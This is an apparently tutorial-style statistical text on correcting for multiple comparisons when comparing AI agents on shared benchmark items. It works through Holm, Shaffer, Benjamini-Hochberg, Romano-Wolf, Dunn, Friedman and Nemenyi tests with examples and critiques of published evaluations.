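García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, explain that the multiplier at each step is the largest number of equalities that could still hold, given how many the procedure has already rejected. With four agents, all six equalities hold if all the agents are equal, and three hold if one agent differs and the other three are equal. Four or five true equalities are impossible, so the multipliers are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, compared with Holm's 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With ten agents, the second multiplier is 36 instead of 44.

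| Pair | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.0020 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| A and B | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 0.0195 | 0.0098 |
| B and C | 0.084 | 0.25 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

At α = 0.05, the differences between A and B and between A and C are significant with every method, while the difference between B and C is not significant with any. At α = 0.01, the difference between A and B is significant only with Shaffer's procedure or no correction.

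Holm's adjusted p-values are never larger than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values. In a second analysis, Mandujano Reyes compared six openly available models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs were significant without correction, and three were significant with either Bonferroni or Holm. When Mandujano Reyes used a mixed model instead of paired tests, one of the three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, had p = 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It would have been significant under Holm's procedure, because two other pairs had already passed and the threshold was therefore 0.05/13 = 0.0038.

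García and Herrera give an example with larger differences between the methods. They compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which gives ten pairs. Multiplying every p-value by ten left four significant differences, while Holm's procedure found five and Shaffer's six. A fourth procedure, by Bergmann and Hommel, found eight by checking every logically possible combination of equalities. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 51 for five classifiers to 21,146 for nine.

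With Holm's procedure, the result for one pair depends on the results for the others. *EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of computer-use agents, gives an example with a family of twelve tests. When one condition wins eight tasks and loses none, the p-value is 0.0078. If that is the smallest in the family, the adjusted value is 12 × 0.0078 = 0.094. If six other tests have smaller p-values and are all significant, it is 6 × 0.0078 = 0.047. The multiplier is smaller in the second case because the procedure has already rejected six null hypotheses, leaving only six that could produce a false positive.

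Corrections also increase the minimum number of items for the exact signed-rank test. With any of these three procedures, one agent must win at least 7 items without a loss before the first of 3 comparisons can be significant at 0.05. The minimum is 11 items for 45 comparisons and 15 for 780.

### Controlling the share of false findings

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. If V of R significant differences are false positives, the FDR is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study, with the ratio counted as zero when nothing is significant.

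The procedure takes three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last one in the list that is at or below iα/m, where i is its position.
3. Declare that difference and every earlier one significant.

For the three agents, the thresholds at α = 0.05 are 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. The first two p-values are below their thresholds, but the third, 0.084, is not. The adjusted values are 0.0059, 0.0146 and 0.084.

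If no agents differ, every significant result is a false positive. V/R is then 1 whenever anything is significant, so the FDR equals the FWER. When some differences are real, the FDR can be lower than the FWER. A researcher who controls the FDR at 5% and finds 40 significant differences can expect about two of them to be false positives. If the researcher controls the FWER at 5% instead, the chance of any false positives is at most 5%.

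With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the easy comparisons in a family can make the test of a close one much less strict. Suppose five agents are strong and five are weak, so 25 of the 45 pairs differ by a wide margin. Once these 25 have passed, Benjamini-Hochberg counts the next pair as different if its p-value is at most 26 × 0.05/45 = 0.029, while Holm's procedure requires 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If the five strong agents are actually equal, the chance of finding a false difference among them with Benjamini-Hochberg is well above 5%, and these are the comparisons most readers care about.

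A World Bank blog post on these methods says that the choice between controlling the FWER and the FDR depends on how harmful false rejections are compared with the value of extra power. FDR control suits a first screening of many prompt templates, where the researcher will test the promising ones again on new items. FWER control is more appropriate for a claim that one agent is better than all the others. The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation, which a set of all pairwise comparisons does not guarantee.

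### Romano-Wolf resampling

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible relationship between the tests. Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020), in *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, show how much this costs when the tests are positively correlated. They consider 100 one-sided tests and calculate the p-value threshold that would keep the FWER at 5%:

| Correlation between tests | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
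|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each test | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 0.0032 | 0.0089 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni uses 0.0005 in every case. At a correlation of 0.9, a threshold almost 18 times as high would be safe. If the correlation is 1, all the tests give the same result, and no correction is needed.

The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates the right threshold from the data. For agents that answered the same items, it works as follows:

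1. For each pair, divide the mean difference by its standard error to get a t statistic. In the ten-item dataset these are 7.0 for A and C, 2.5 for A and B, and 1.9 for B and C.
2. Draw a new set of items at random with replacement, keeping all the agents' scores on an item together.
3. Recalculate each pair's t statistic after subtracting the mean difference in the original data, so that the new values show only chance variation. Record the largest one, ignoring signs.
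4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed.
5. Declare the pairs above the threshold significant, remove them and find a new threshold for the remaining pairs. Stop when no more pairs pass.

Keeping each item's scores together preserves the correlation between comparisons. When the comparisons are strongly correlated, their t statistics rise and fall together, so the largest of 45 is not much larger than a typical one. This lowers the threshold, so the procedure can detect smaller differences.

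Ten items are too few to estimate the threshold reliably, so the worked example stops at the first step. The procedure also replaces the signed-rank test with a direct test of average scores, whereas Holm's and Shaffer's procedures can correct p-values from any test.

### How the corrections perform on evaluation data

Arawjo compared these methods on the same kinds of simulated scores as for the two-agent tests, with 3 to 20 agents and 15 to 1,000 items. Each table cell shows the FWER followed by power, defined here as the share of datasets in which the best agent differs significantly from every other agent. This is a demanding standard.

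| Method | Pass/fail | Continuous | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% / 21.0% | 3.1% / 39.3% | 2.9% / 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.3% / 21.9% | 3.1% / 40.5% | 2.9% / 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% / 22.8% | 3.1% / 41.6% | 2.9% / 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% / 22.8% | 4.0% / 41.5% | 4.3% / 40.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% / 26.0% | 3.5% / 45.5% | 3.2% / 44.4% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% / 7.8% | 1.9% / 36.4% | 0.6% / 31.9% |

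Benjamini-Hochberg has the most power, but Arawjo includes it only for reference because it does not control the FWER. Its low error rates here are not evidence of that control, because the procedure keeps the FWER low when all the agents are equal but not when some differ.

Friedman-Nemenyi, long a standard method for comparing machine-learning classifiers, is by far the most conservative. It ranks the agents on each item and compares their average ranks. For pass/fail scores, it almost never gives a false positive, but it identifies the best agent only about a third as often as Shaffer's procedure. The usual formula for its standard error assumes no ties, but pass/fail scores are mostly tied. García and Herrera also advise against the Nemenyi test because it can miss obvious differences.

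Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. With real pass/fail scores and ten items, Romano-Wolf had an FWER of 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for Shaffer's procedure. Even with 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons if any agent has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, because Romano-Wolf can then give too many false positives.

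However, the results do not show a clear advantage for Romano-Wolf. Its FWER is closer to 5%, which would normally mean more power, but its average power is the same as Shaffer's procedure. On the real pass/fail scores, its power is slightly lower, at 14.3% compared with 15.1% for Shaffer's. These averages combine small and large benchmarks, so they could hide an advantage for Romano-Wolf on the larger ones. Still, a researcher who planned to use the signed-rank test can keep it and apply Shaffer's procedure at any sample size with little apparent loss.

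The choice among Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer makes little difference to power. Shaffer's procedure gains only about two percentage points over Bonferroni, without raising the FWER.

### Neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard

Leaderboard ranks can suggest differences between models that are not statistically significant. Chandrahas tested this in *evalci* using nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.3 points), Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3 70B (1.0 point), and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.8 points).

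Correcting for all 36 pairs was right even though the analysis highlights only eight. Nobody knew before the models were scored which ones would be neighbours in the ranking, so any pair could have become one of the eight.

The three gaps have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. They were the last three in Holm's sorted list, so their p-values were multiplied by 3, 2 and 1. The first product was 0.065, and the other two were raised to match it because Holm's adjusted values cannot decrease along the list. Without correction, all three gaps would have been significant at 0.05.

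The lack of pairing probably matters more than the correction here. Only the models' overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and notes that a paired one could find more of the gaps significant. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's measurements suggest it often does, all three adjusted p-values would fall below 0.01. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models were tied, and it is a good reason to publish item-level scores.

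The other five gaps all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, the smallest the calculation could produce. Chandrahas used a permutation test, whose p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(number of random shuffles + 1). That minimum was evidently 0.0001, which becomes 0.0036 when multiplied by the 36 comparisons. With 780 comparisons, the same setting could not give an adjusted p-value below 0.078, so no difference could be significant, however large. Researchers who use resampling tests for many comparisons therefore need to increase the number of shuffles.

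### Uncorrected bootstrap intervals

Confidence intervals also need a correction if researchers use them to decide which differences are real. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, asked six language models to summarise eight abstracts from yeast research. They compared six prompting methods with a plain instruction on several measures of how closely each summary matched the abstract or its key sentences, which produced 60 comparisons.

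Jaaouine and King analysed each comparison with both a signed-rank test, corrected by Holm's procedure, and an uncorrected 95% bootstrap interval for the median difference. A comparison was significant by the bootstrap if the interval excluded zero. Every comparison significant by the signed-rank test was also significant by the bootstrap, but 30% of the significant comparisons were significant only by the bootstrap. They took this as a sign that the corrected test had prevented overestimation, and they discussed only results significant by both methods.

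That was a sensible precaution, but the 30% does not measure the effect of the correction alone. The two analyses also used different tests, and bootstrap intervals are often too narrow in small samples. Running the signed-rank tests without Holm's correction would have separated the effect of the correction from the effect of changing tests.

The Šidák method, which Arawjo recommends for benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, is a simple way to correct the intervals. It reverses the formula for independent tests to give each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m), which is 98.3% for three comparisons and 99.9% for 60.

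The pilot also used too few abstracts, which no correction for multiple comparisons can fix. Each signed-rank test used 48 differences, one for each combination of abstract and model, but these came from only eight abstracts. Averaging over the models would leave eight differences, for which the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value in a family of 60 to be at most 0.05/60 = 0.0008, so none of the comparisons could support a claim about new abstracts.

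## Dunn's all-pairs procedure and the Friedman test for three or more agents

A researcher can rank all the agents together instead of testing every pair separately. The researcher first runs an omnibus test to check whether any agents differ, then a post-hoc test to look for the pairs that do. For separate samples, the usual combination is the Kruskal-Wallis test followed by Dunn's test. When the agents answered the same items, the Friedman test replaces Kruskal-Wallis. On the ten-item dataset, Kruskal-Wallis gives p = 0.63 and Friedman gives p = 0.0007.

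### Ranking all thirty scores together

The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the Mann-Whitney test to three or more samples. It pools all N scores, ranks them from 1 to N and averages the ranks for each agent. If all the scores come from the same distribution, each agent's mean rank should be close to (N + 1)/2. The statistic H measures how far the mean ranks are from that value:

H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(R̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

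Here nᵢ is the number of scores for agent i and R̄ᵢ is their mean rank. The thirty scores in the dataset contain no ties, so A's score of 5 gets rank 1 and C's score of 94 gets rank 30.

| Agent | Ranks of its ten scores | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 21, 25, 29 | 13.6 |
| B | 3, 7, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20, 22, 24, 28 | 15.5 |
| C | 4, 6, 10, 13, 16, 19, 23, 26, 27, 30 | 17.4 |

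The expected mean rank is 15.5, so

H = 12/930 × 10 × (1.9² + 0² + 1.9²) = 0.93

The researcher compares H with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of agents minus one. With two degrees of freedom, p = 0.63.

H also equals N − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that lies between agents. Here that share is 0.93/29, or about 3%. The other 97% lies within agents, because each agent does well on some items and badly on others. Since the share cannot exceed 1, H cannot exceed N − 1, and a published value above that limit must be an error.

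Ties make the ranks vary less than the formula assumes. Software therefore divides H by 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N³ − N), where t is the number of scores in each group of ties. If half of the thirty scores were 0 and half were 1, the divisor would be 0.75. Without the correction, the test would be too conservative.

### Dunn's test for each pair

In 1964, the statistician Olive Jean Dunn proposed comparing pairs with the same pooled ranks. For agents i and j,

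z = (R̄ᵢ − R̄ⱼ) / √[N(N + 1)/12 × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)]

Ties reduce the N(N + 1)/12 term by Σ(t³ − t)/(12(N − 1)). In the example, the denominator is √(77.5 × 0.2) = 3.94 for every pair. The largest gap, between A and C, gives z = 3.8/3.94 = 0.97 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.33. The other two pairs each have z = 0.48 and p = 0.63, so no pair is close to significant, even before correction.

Dunn's test controls the family-wise error rate only if its p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons, so "Dunn's test" is an incomplete description unless the researcher also names the adjustment. Dunn's own proposal divided α equally among the comparisons, as Bonferroni's correction does. By default, however, dunn.test in R and scikit-posthocs in Python leave the p-values unadjusted, while PMCMRplus in R applies Holm's procedure. The default p-values from dunn.test are also one-sided, so they have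 to be compared with α/2. Setting the method explicitly in the script avoids relying on these defaults.

Dunn's tests still need adjustment for multiple comparisons after a significant omnibus test. Suppose nine agents are equally good and a tenth is much worse. The Kruskal-Wallis test will almost always be significant because of the tenth agent, and uncorrected Dunn tests will often produce false positives among the other nine.

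Comparing the agents only with one baseline takes fewer tests than comparing all pairs, so the threshold for z is lower. With ten agents and Bonferroni's correction at α = 0.05, z must reach 2.77 instead of 3.26. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) mentions a newly proposed method and the best-performing one as possible baselines. A researcher can choose the new method in advance, but the best performer is known only after the results are in, so comparisons with it still need a stricter correction, such as the one for all pairs.

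### Why Dunn's test found nothing

Dunn's test assumes that each agent answered a different set of items. Its result would be reasonable if the thirty scores came from thirty different items. A's scores alone range from 5 to 90, so a difference of a few ranks between agents could easily come from one agent getting harder items.

The agents in the example answered the same items, and C scored higher than A on all ten, which is why the signed-rank test separated them. It also separated A from B. Dunn's test does not use the pairing between scores on the same item, so it counts differences in item difficulty as noise. Shuffling C's ten scores across the items would leave every pooled rank unchanged, although C would no longer beat A on every item. With the same overlap between the agents' scores, Dunn's test would need roughly 60 items per agent to separate A from C after Bonferroni correction.

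### Independent runs of nine models

Dunn's test is appropriate when the conditions have different items, such as when a researcher randomly assigns each incoming task to one of several agents. Without random assignment, an agent could score higher because it received easier tasks, and no test could rule that out.

Dunn's test can also be appropriate when several models repeat a single task. In *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams*, Rouabhia and Hadjadj (2025) asked nine language models to add the methods (operations) that each class needs to the same software design, a diagram of 21 classes for a waste-recycling system. Each model did this ten times. Rouabhia and Hadjadj compared the models with the Kruskal-Wallis test, then Dunn's test with Holm's correction.

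It was right to treat the samples as independent when comparing the number of methods per diagram, because the third run of Claude 3.7 has no special connection with the third run of GPT-4o. The models differed clearly (H = 51.85, p < 0.0001), and Claude 3.7 added significantly more methods than Grok 3, Llama 4 and Mistral. This result applies to new runs on the same diagram. The comparison used only one diagram, so it can't show whether Claude would also add the most methods to other designs.

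Another of Rouabhia and Hadjadj's results has a problem with the unit of analysis. They report H = 383.21 for the richness of method signatures, such as the number of parameters, but H cannot exceed 89 with 90 diagrams. They must have treated the 3,373 methods the models wrote as independent observations. Methods from the same run are related, so averaging over the methods in each run would have been safer.

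### Three AI tutors and the same exercises

*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (De Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used the same sequence of tests on paired data. Six judges posed as beginners learning C programming and worked through 25 exercises with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek under each of three teaching strategies. They rated every conversation on scales from 0 to 5, which gave each model 150 evaluations per strategy. After a Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality, the researchers used Kruskal-Wallis followed by Dunn's test with Bonferroni correction.

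The analysis makes two errors with opposite effects, so the published p-values could be too large or too small. It ignores that the models shared exercises and judges, so a hard exercise or a strict judge adds noise to the comparison. It also counts 150 evaluations as independent, although one judge who dislikes a model can lower 25 of its ratings. Averaging each model's six ratings for each exercise and running a Friedman test on the 25 exercises would fix both problems for a claim about new exercises, but a claim about new judges would rest on six observations.

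One of their results shows how an omnibus test and its post-hoc test can disagree. When the models taught through examples, the ratings for level of detail differed significantly overall (H = 6.16, p = 0.046), but Dunn's test found no significant pair. With three equally large groups, H is two-thirds of the sum of the three squared z values. If H is 6.16, the largest z must lie between 2.15, when two models have the same mean rank, and 2.48, when the third is halfway between the others. With Bonferroni's correction, a pair needs a z of 2.39 to be significant. ChatGPT and DeepSeek had similar average ratings (4.49 and 4.43) and Gemini's was lower (4.22), which suggests that the largest z was near 2.15. The data give some evidence that the models differ, but not enough to identify which ones do.

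### Ranking the agents within each item

The Friedman test, which Milton Friedman published in 1937, ranks the agents separately on each item, from 1 for the lowest score to k for the highest, where k is the number of agents. Adding 50 points to every agent's score on an item doesn't change their ranks, so differences in difficulty between items don't affect the result.

| Items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
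| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 to 8, each | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 and 10, each | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 12 | 19 | 29 |
| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If the agents are interchangeable, every order is equally likely on every item, and each rank sum Rⱼ should be near n(k + 1)/2, which is 20 here. The test statistic is

χ² = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × Σ(Rⱼ − n(k + 1)/2)² = 0.1 × (8² + 1² + 9²) = 14.6

Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gives p = 0.0007. Ties within an item again require a correction.

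The chi-squared distribution is an approximation. *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* gives a rule of thumb that it works for more than ten datasets and more than five algorithms, and recommends special tables otherwise. Ten items and three agents meet neither condition. Three agents can finish in six orders, so ten items have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 equally likely combinations, and 11,118 of them give a χ² of at least 14.6. The exact p-value is therefore 0.0002. The approximation gave a larger p-value, but the conclusion is the same.

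The Friedman test does not use the size of the differences between scores, so C's one-point lead over B on item 8 counts as much as its 12-point lead on item 7. With only two agents, the test uses only which agent scored higher on each item, and it becomes the sign test. For pass/fail scores, it becomes Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more agents.

### Three ways to compare pairs on shared items

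After a significant Friedman test, a researcher can look for the differing pairs in several ways:

- **Nemenyi's test** declares two agents different if their mean ranks differ by at least a critical difference, q√(k(k + 1)/(6n)). The value of q comes from the distribution of the largest gap among k equally good agents, so the test already corrects for comparing all pairs. For three agents at α = 0.05, q is 2.343 and the critical difference is 1.05.
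- **z-tests on the Friedman ranks** divide the same gap by √(k(k + 1)/(6n)), and the researcher adjusts the p-values with a method such as Holm's. Some programs call this Dunn's test as well, so a paper that reports "Friedman with Dunn" may have kept the pairing.
- **Corrected signed-rank tests** ignore the joint ranking and return to the differences between two agents at a time.

The table shows all three on the ten items, with Holm's correction for the two that need one.

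| Pair | Gap in mean rank (Nemenyi requires 1.05) | z-test on Friedman ranks | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.7 | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.006 |
| A and B | 0.7 | p = 0.12 | p = 0.020 |
| B and C | 1.0 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.084 |

All three separate A from C at α = 0.05, but only the signed-rank test separates A from B. The Friedman ranks give more evidence for a difference between B and C than between A and B, because C beat B on nine of the ten items while B beat A on only eight. The signed-rank test reverses this order because it also uses the margins. C's only loss to B was by 16 points, the largest gap between them, while B's two losses to A were by one and two points.

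For small benchmarks, Eisinga and colleagues recommend exact p-values instead of the normal approximation. They derive the distribution of the difference between two rank sums and find that the approximation is good except for very small p-values. In the example, the approximation is likewise proportionally closer for B and C (0.025, compared with an exact uncorrected p-value of 0.031) than for A and C (0.00014, compared with 0.00004). Errors in very small p-values matter more when a researcher has to multiply p-values by a large number of comparisons.

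Eisinga and colleagues also list a third critical difference, based on a chi-squared value, that some textbooks recommend. With ten agents, a gap must reach 3.16 standard errors under Nemenyi's test, 3.26 with Bonferroni's correction and 4.11 with the chi-squared version. The chi-squared version makes real differences much harder to detect.

Errors in the code are another risk, and some are easy to catch. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) describes one in a published benchmark of methods for predicting software defects. A reader noticed that one method had a higher average on an accuracy measure than another but a lower rank score. The raw data showed that the first method was better on all three products in that dataset, and the researchers traced the problem to their implementation of Nemenyi's test. A method that beats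 another on every item must have the better mean rank of the two, whichever other methods are compared.

### When other agents change the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to both Nemenyi's test and z-tests on Friedman ranks. In these tests, the gap in mean rank between agents A and B depends on how many other agents score between them. Adding or removing another agent can therefore change the result for A and B, even if their scores stay the same.

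Their example has five algorithms and 20 datasets. In the terms used here, A and B each win ten items by 30 points:

| Agent | Score on each of items 1–10 | Score on each of items 11–20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 4.5 |

A and B have the same average score, and a t-test, a signed-rank test and a sign test all give p = 1. But B ranks four places above A when it wins, because the other three agents score between them, and only one place below A when it loses. Their mean ranks therefore differ by 1.5, which exceeds the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 1.4, so B is significantly better by this test.

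On a larger benchmark, adding one agent can be enough to produce a significant difference between two evenly matched agents. If A and B each beat the other on 25 of 50 items, and C ranks between them only on the items B wins, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 0.5. This exceeds Nemenyi's critical difference for three agents and 50 items, which is 0.47.

This could easily happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a team compares its new agent with a competitor and with several weaker versions of the new agent, each missing one component. When the new agent beats the competitor, the weaker versions may finish between them, putting the new agent several ranks ahead. When the competitor wins, the weaker versions finish below both, so the new agent is only one rank behind. Benavoli and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with this example.

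Extra agents can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other algorithms were much better than both. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time. The other three algorithms always ranked above A and B, so beating A put B only one rank ahead. The mean-ranks formula for five algorithms assumes a variance five times as large as the sign test does, so B had to beat A on all 20 datasets for the mean-ranks test to detect the difference.

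The formula's variance can also be too small. For example, A and B might be equally good but erratic, so that on every item one of them, at random, ranks first out of five and the other ranks last. The gap on each item is then four ranks in a random direction, with a variance of 16, while the formula assumes 5. With many items, the test would find a false difference between these two agents about 12% of the time, even after Bonferroni's correction for all ten pairs. The formula is correct only if all five agents are interchangeable, but researchers usually use it after rejecting that hypothesis with the Friedman test.

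Benavoli and colleagues also found the effect in real results from seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes with a variant called hidden naive Bayes, alongside each of the ten possible pairs of the other five classifiers. The difference between the two naive Bayes classifiers was significant in seven of the ten sets, while the signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 every time. They recommend corrected signed-rank tests, or sign tests if the differences are not symmetric.

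Dunn's test has the same weakness with separate samples. In the UML study, every diagram from Claude 3.7 had at least 63 methods and every diagram from ChatGPT-o3 had at most 61. A Mann-Whitney test on these two models alone would give p = 0.00001, or 0.0004 after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs. Yet Rouabhia and Hadjadj do not list this pair among those that differed significantly in Dunn's test. Most diagrams from the other models had fewer methods than either model's, so they added little to the difference between the two mean ranks. If none had fallen between the two models, the mean ranks would have differed by only ten and z would have been 0.86.

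### What joint ranks can still offer

Joint ranks can provide information about the margin between two agents. If three other agents finish between A and B, the gap was probably larger than if none did. This is useful when items are scored on different scales, such as seconds on one task and accuracy on another, because the signed-rank test would have to compare those differences directly. But the number of agents between A and B is a poor measure of the gap, because it depends on how many other agents the researcher chose to test and how good they are.

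Holm's procedure also makes the verdict on one pair depend on the others, but only to account for the number of chances for a false positive. It leaves the pair's uncorrected p-value unchanged, whereas joint ranks change the evidence about the pair itself.

The case for joint ranks is strongest with very small samples. With six items, the exact signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.031, so no pair can be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even three comparisons. Nemenyi's test can still separate agents whose mean ranks are far apart. Its extra power comes from assuming that all the agents are interchangeable, so a significant result for a pair is weaker evidence about those two agents than a significant signed-rank test would be.

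Corrected signed-rank tests are the better choice for an ordinary AI benchmark with one scoring scale and dozens of shared items. They do not need a Friedman test first, because the correction already controls the family-wise error rate. In Arawjo's simulations, Nemenyi's test also had the least power of the methods for comparing several agents.

### When some agents produce no score

The Friedman test needs a score from every agent on every item. The data in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) could not meet this requirement. The researchers asked 17 language models to turn 105 written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, five times each. A diagram received quality scores only if its file was valid, and many files were not. The researchers dropped six models that rarely produced valid files. Among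 the remaining eleven, the share of valid files ranged from 31% for Falcon 3 to 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3.

A Friedman test would have had to discard every description on which any of the eleven models failed. Lauer and colleagues used the Skillings-Mack test, an extension that allows gaps. It ranks only the agents with a score on an item, and each agent then contributes

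√(12/(kᵢ + 1)) × (rank − (kᵢ + 1)/2)

where kᵢ is the number of agents with a score on that item. A missing agent contributes zero, as if it had received the average rank. If B had crashed on item 4 of the ten-item dataset, A and C would have ranks 1 and 2 there, and their contributions would be −1 and 1. On an item with all three scores, the contributions of the lowest and highest agents are −1.73 and 1.73. The test adds up each agent's contributions and combines the totals into a chi-squared statistic, which equals Friedman's when nothing is missing. In this study it found significant differences in all three kinds of quality: syntactic, pragmatic (how easy the diagram is to understand) and semantic.

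The zero is fair only if failures are unrelated to quality. A model that fails mainly on hard descriptions is left out of the comparisons it would probably lose. Falcon 3 had the highest average syntactic quality, 0.908, but that average covers only the minority of its attempts that produced a valid file. Lauer and colleagues report validity as a separate score, so readers can see how often each model failed. Researchers who want failures to count against an agent can instead give each failure the lowest score and use the ordinary Friedman test.

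For individual pairs, Lauer and colleagues used signed-rank tests with Bonferroni's correction, which avoids the problem with joint ranks. But some of these tests have as many as 405 pairs from only 105 descriptions. Repeated runs must have counted as separate pairs, so p-values as small as 10⁻³¹ overstate the evidence. The direction of some results is also doubtful. One table lists the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as better than the 32-billion one on syntactic quality, while another reports the same comparison and p-value but lists the larger model as better. The larger model did have the higher average, 0.877 against 0.808. Since the output of a signed-rank test may not show which model scored higher, researchers should check the direction against the scores.

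### Seven methods on six datasets

Cedro and Martens (2026) compared seven methods that explain a machine-learning model's predictions in words in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*. They applied the Friedman test to twelve measures of the text, then Nemenyi's test to the eleven with significant results. Each measure had one value per method on each of six datasets, so n was 6. The critical difference was 3.68 ranks, and the largest possible difference between two methods' mean ranks was 6.

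One measure, which rewards words that express cause and effect, had a highly significant Friedman test (p < 0.001), but no pair of methods differed significantly on it. The cause is probably how the analysis ranked missing scores, rather than the small sample. Cedro and Martens gave missing scores an equal last rank. Three methods had no score on any of the six datasets. Two of them produced single-sentence explanations, which the measure can't score because it depends on how the text develops from one sentence to the next. The third produced several sentences but used none of the listed causal words, which leaves the measure undefined. A fourth method had no score on one dataset.

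That rule can be read in two ways. When three methods share places five to seven, the Friedman test normally gives each of them the average rank, 6. The published Friedman statistic, 29.37, matches this convention exactly. The Nemenyi p-values instead match a calculation that gives each tied method rank 5, the best of the shared places. Under that calculation, the gap between each of the three methods and the best method, XAIstories Narratives, is 3.17 ranks, which is below the critical difference. With average ranks, the gap is 4.25, and all three differences are significant.

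Such a high critical difference also limits what can be concluded from non-significant results. The three strongest methods did not differ significantly on any measure, and Cedro and Martens suggest that these methods' outputs "converge on comparable narrativity scores". But with six datasets, one method could rank three places above another on average without the difference being significant.

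## Setting the significance level at 0.01 on small benchmarks

Some researchers handle multiple comparisons by lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 for every test, without adjusting the p-values. Some also lower α when samples are small, because a large share of significant results can then be false. Lowering α reduces false positives in both situations, but on a benchmark with a few dozen items it also leaves many real differences undetected.

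### The same threshold for every test

In the registered report *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2026) plan to compare development activity, community engagement and code complexity between software projects that use AI libraries and projects that don't. They plan to check the metrics for normality with the Anderson-Darling test and use the signed-rank test if the data are not normal. The signed-rank test needs pairs, so this works only if they match each project that uses AI libraries with a similar one that doesn't. They set α at 0.01 because of "the many statistical tests we will perform" and to balance Type I and Type II errors.

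The first reason holds only for small sets of tests. At α = 0.01, the family-wise error rate (FWER) cannot exceed 5% for up to five tests, but it keeps growing as more tests are added. The table assumes that all the agents are equally good. The fourth column accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share an agent.

| Agents | Pairs | FWER at 0.01, independent tests | FWER at 0.01, all pairs of agents | Bonferroni threshold for a 5% FWER |
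|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 23% | 0.0011 |

A significance level of 0.01 matches Bonferroni's correction for an overall level of 0.05 only when there are five tests. It is stricter than necessary for the three pairwise tests between three agents, which reduces power, and about nine times too lenient for the 45 tests between ten agents.

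A flat threshold has advantages. The researcher can write it down before collecting data, and anyone can check it against a table of p-values. The researcher doesn't have to decide which tests form a family, and so can't choose the family that gives the more convenient answer. Adding a tenth agent to the study also doesn't change whether the difference between agents A and B counts as significant.

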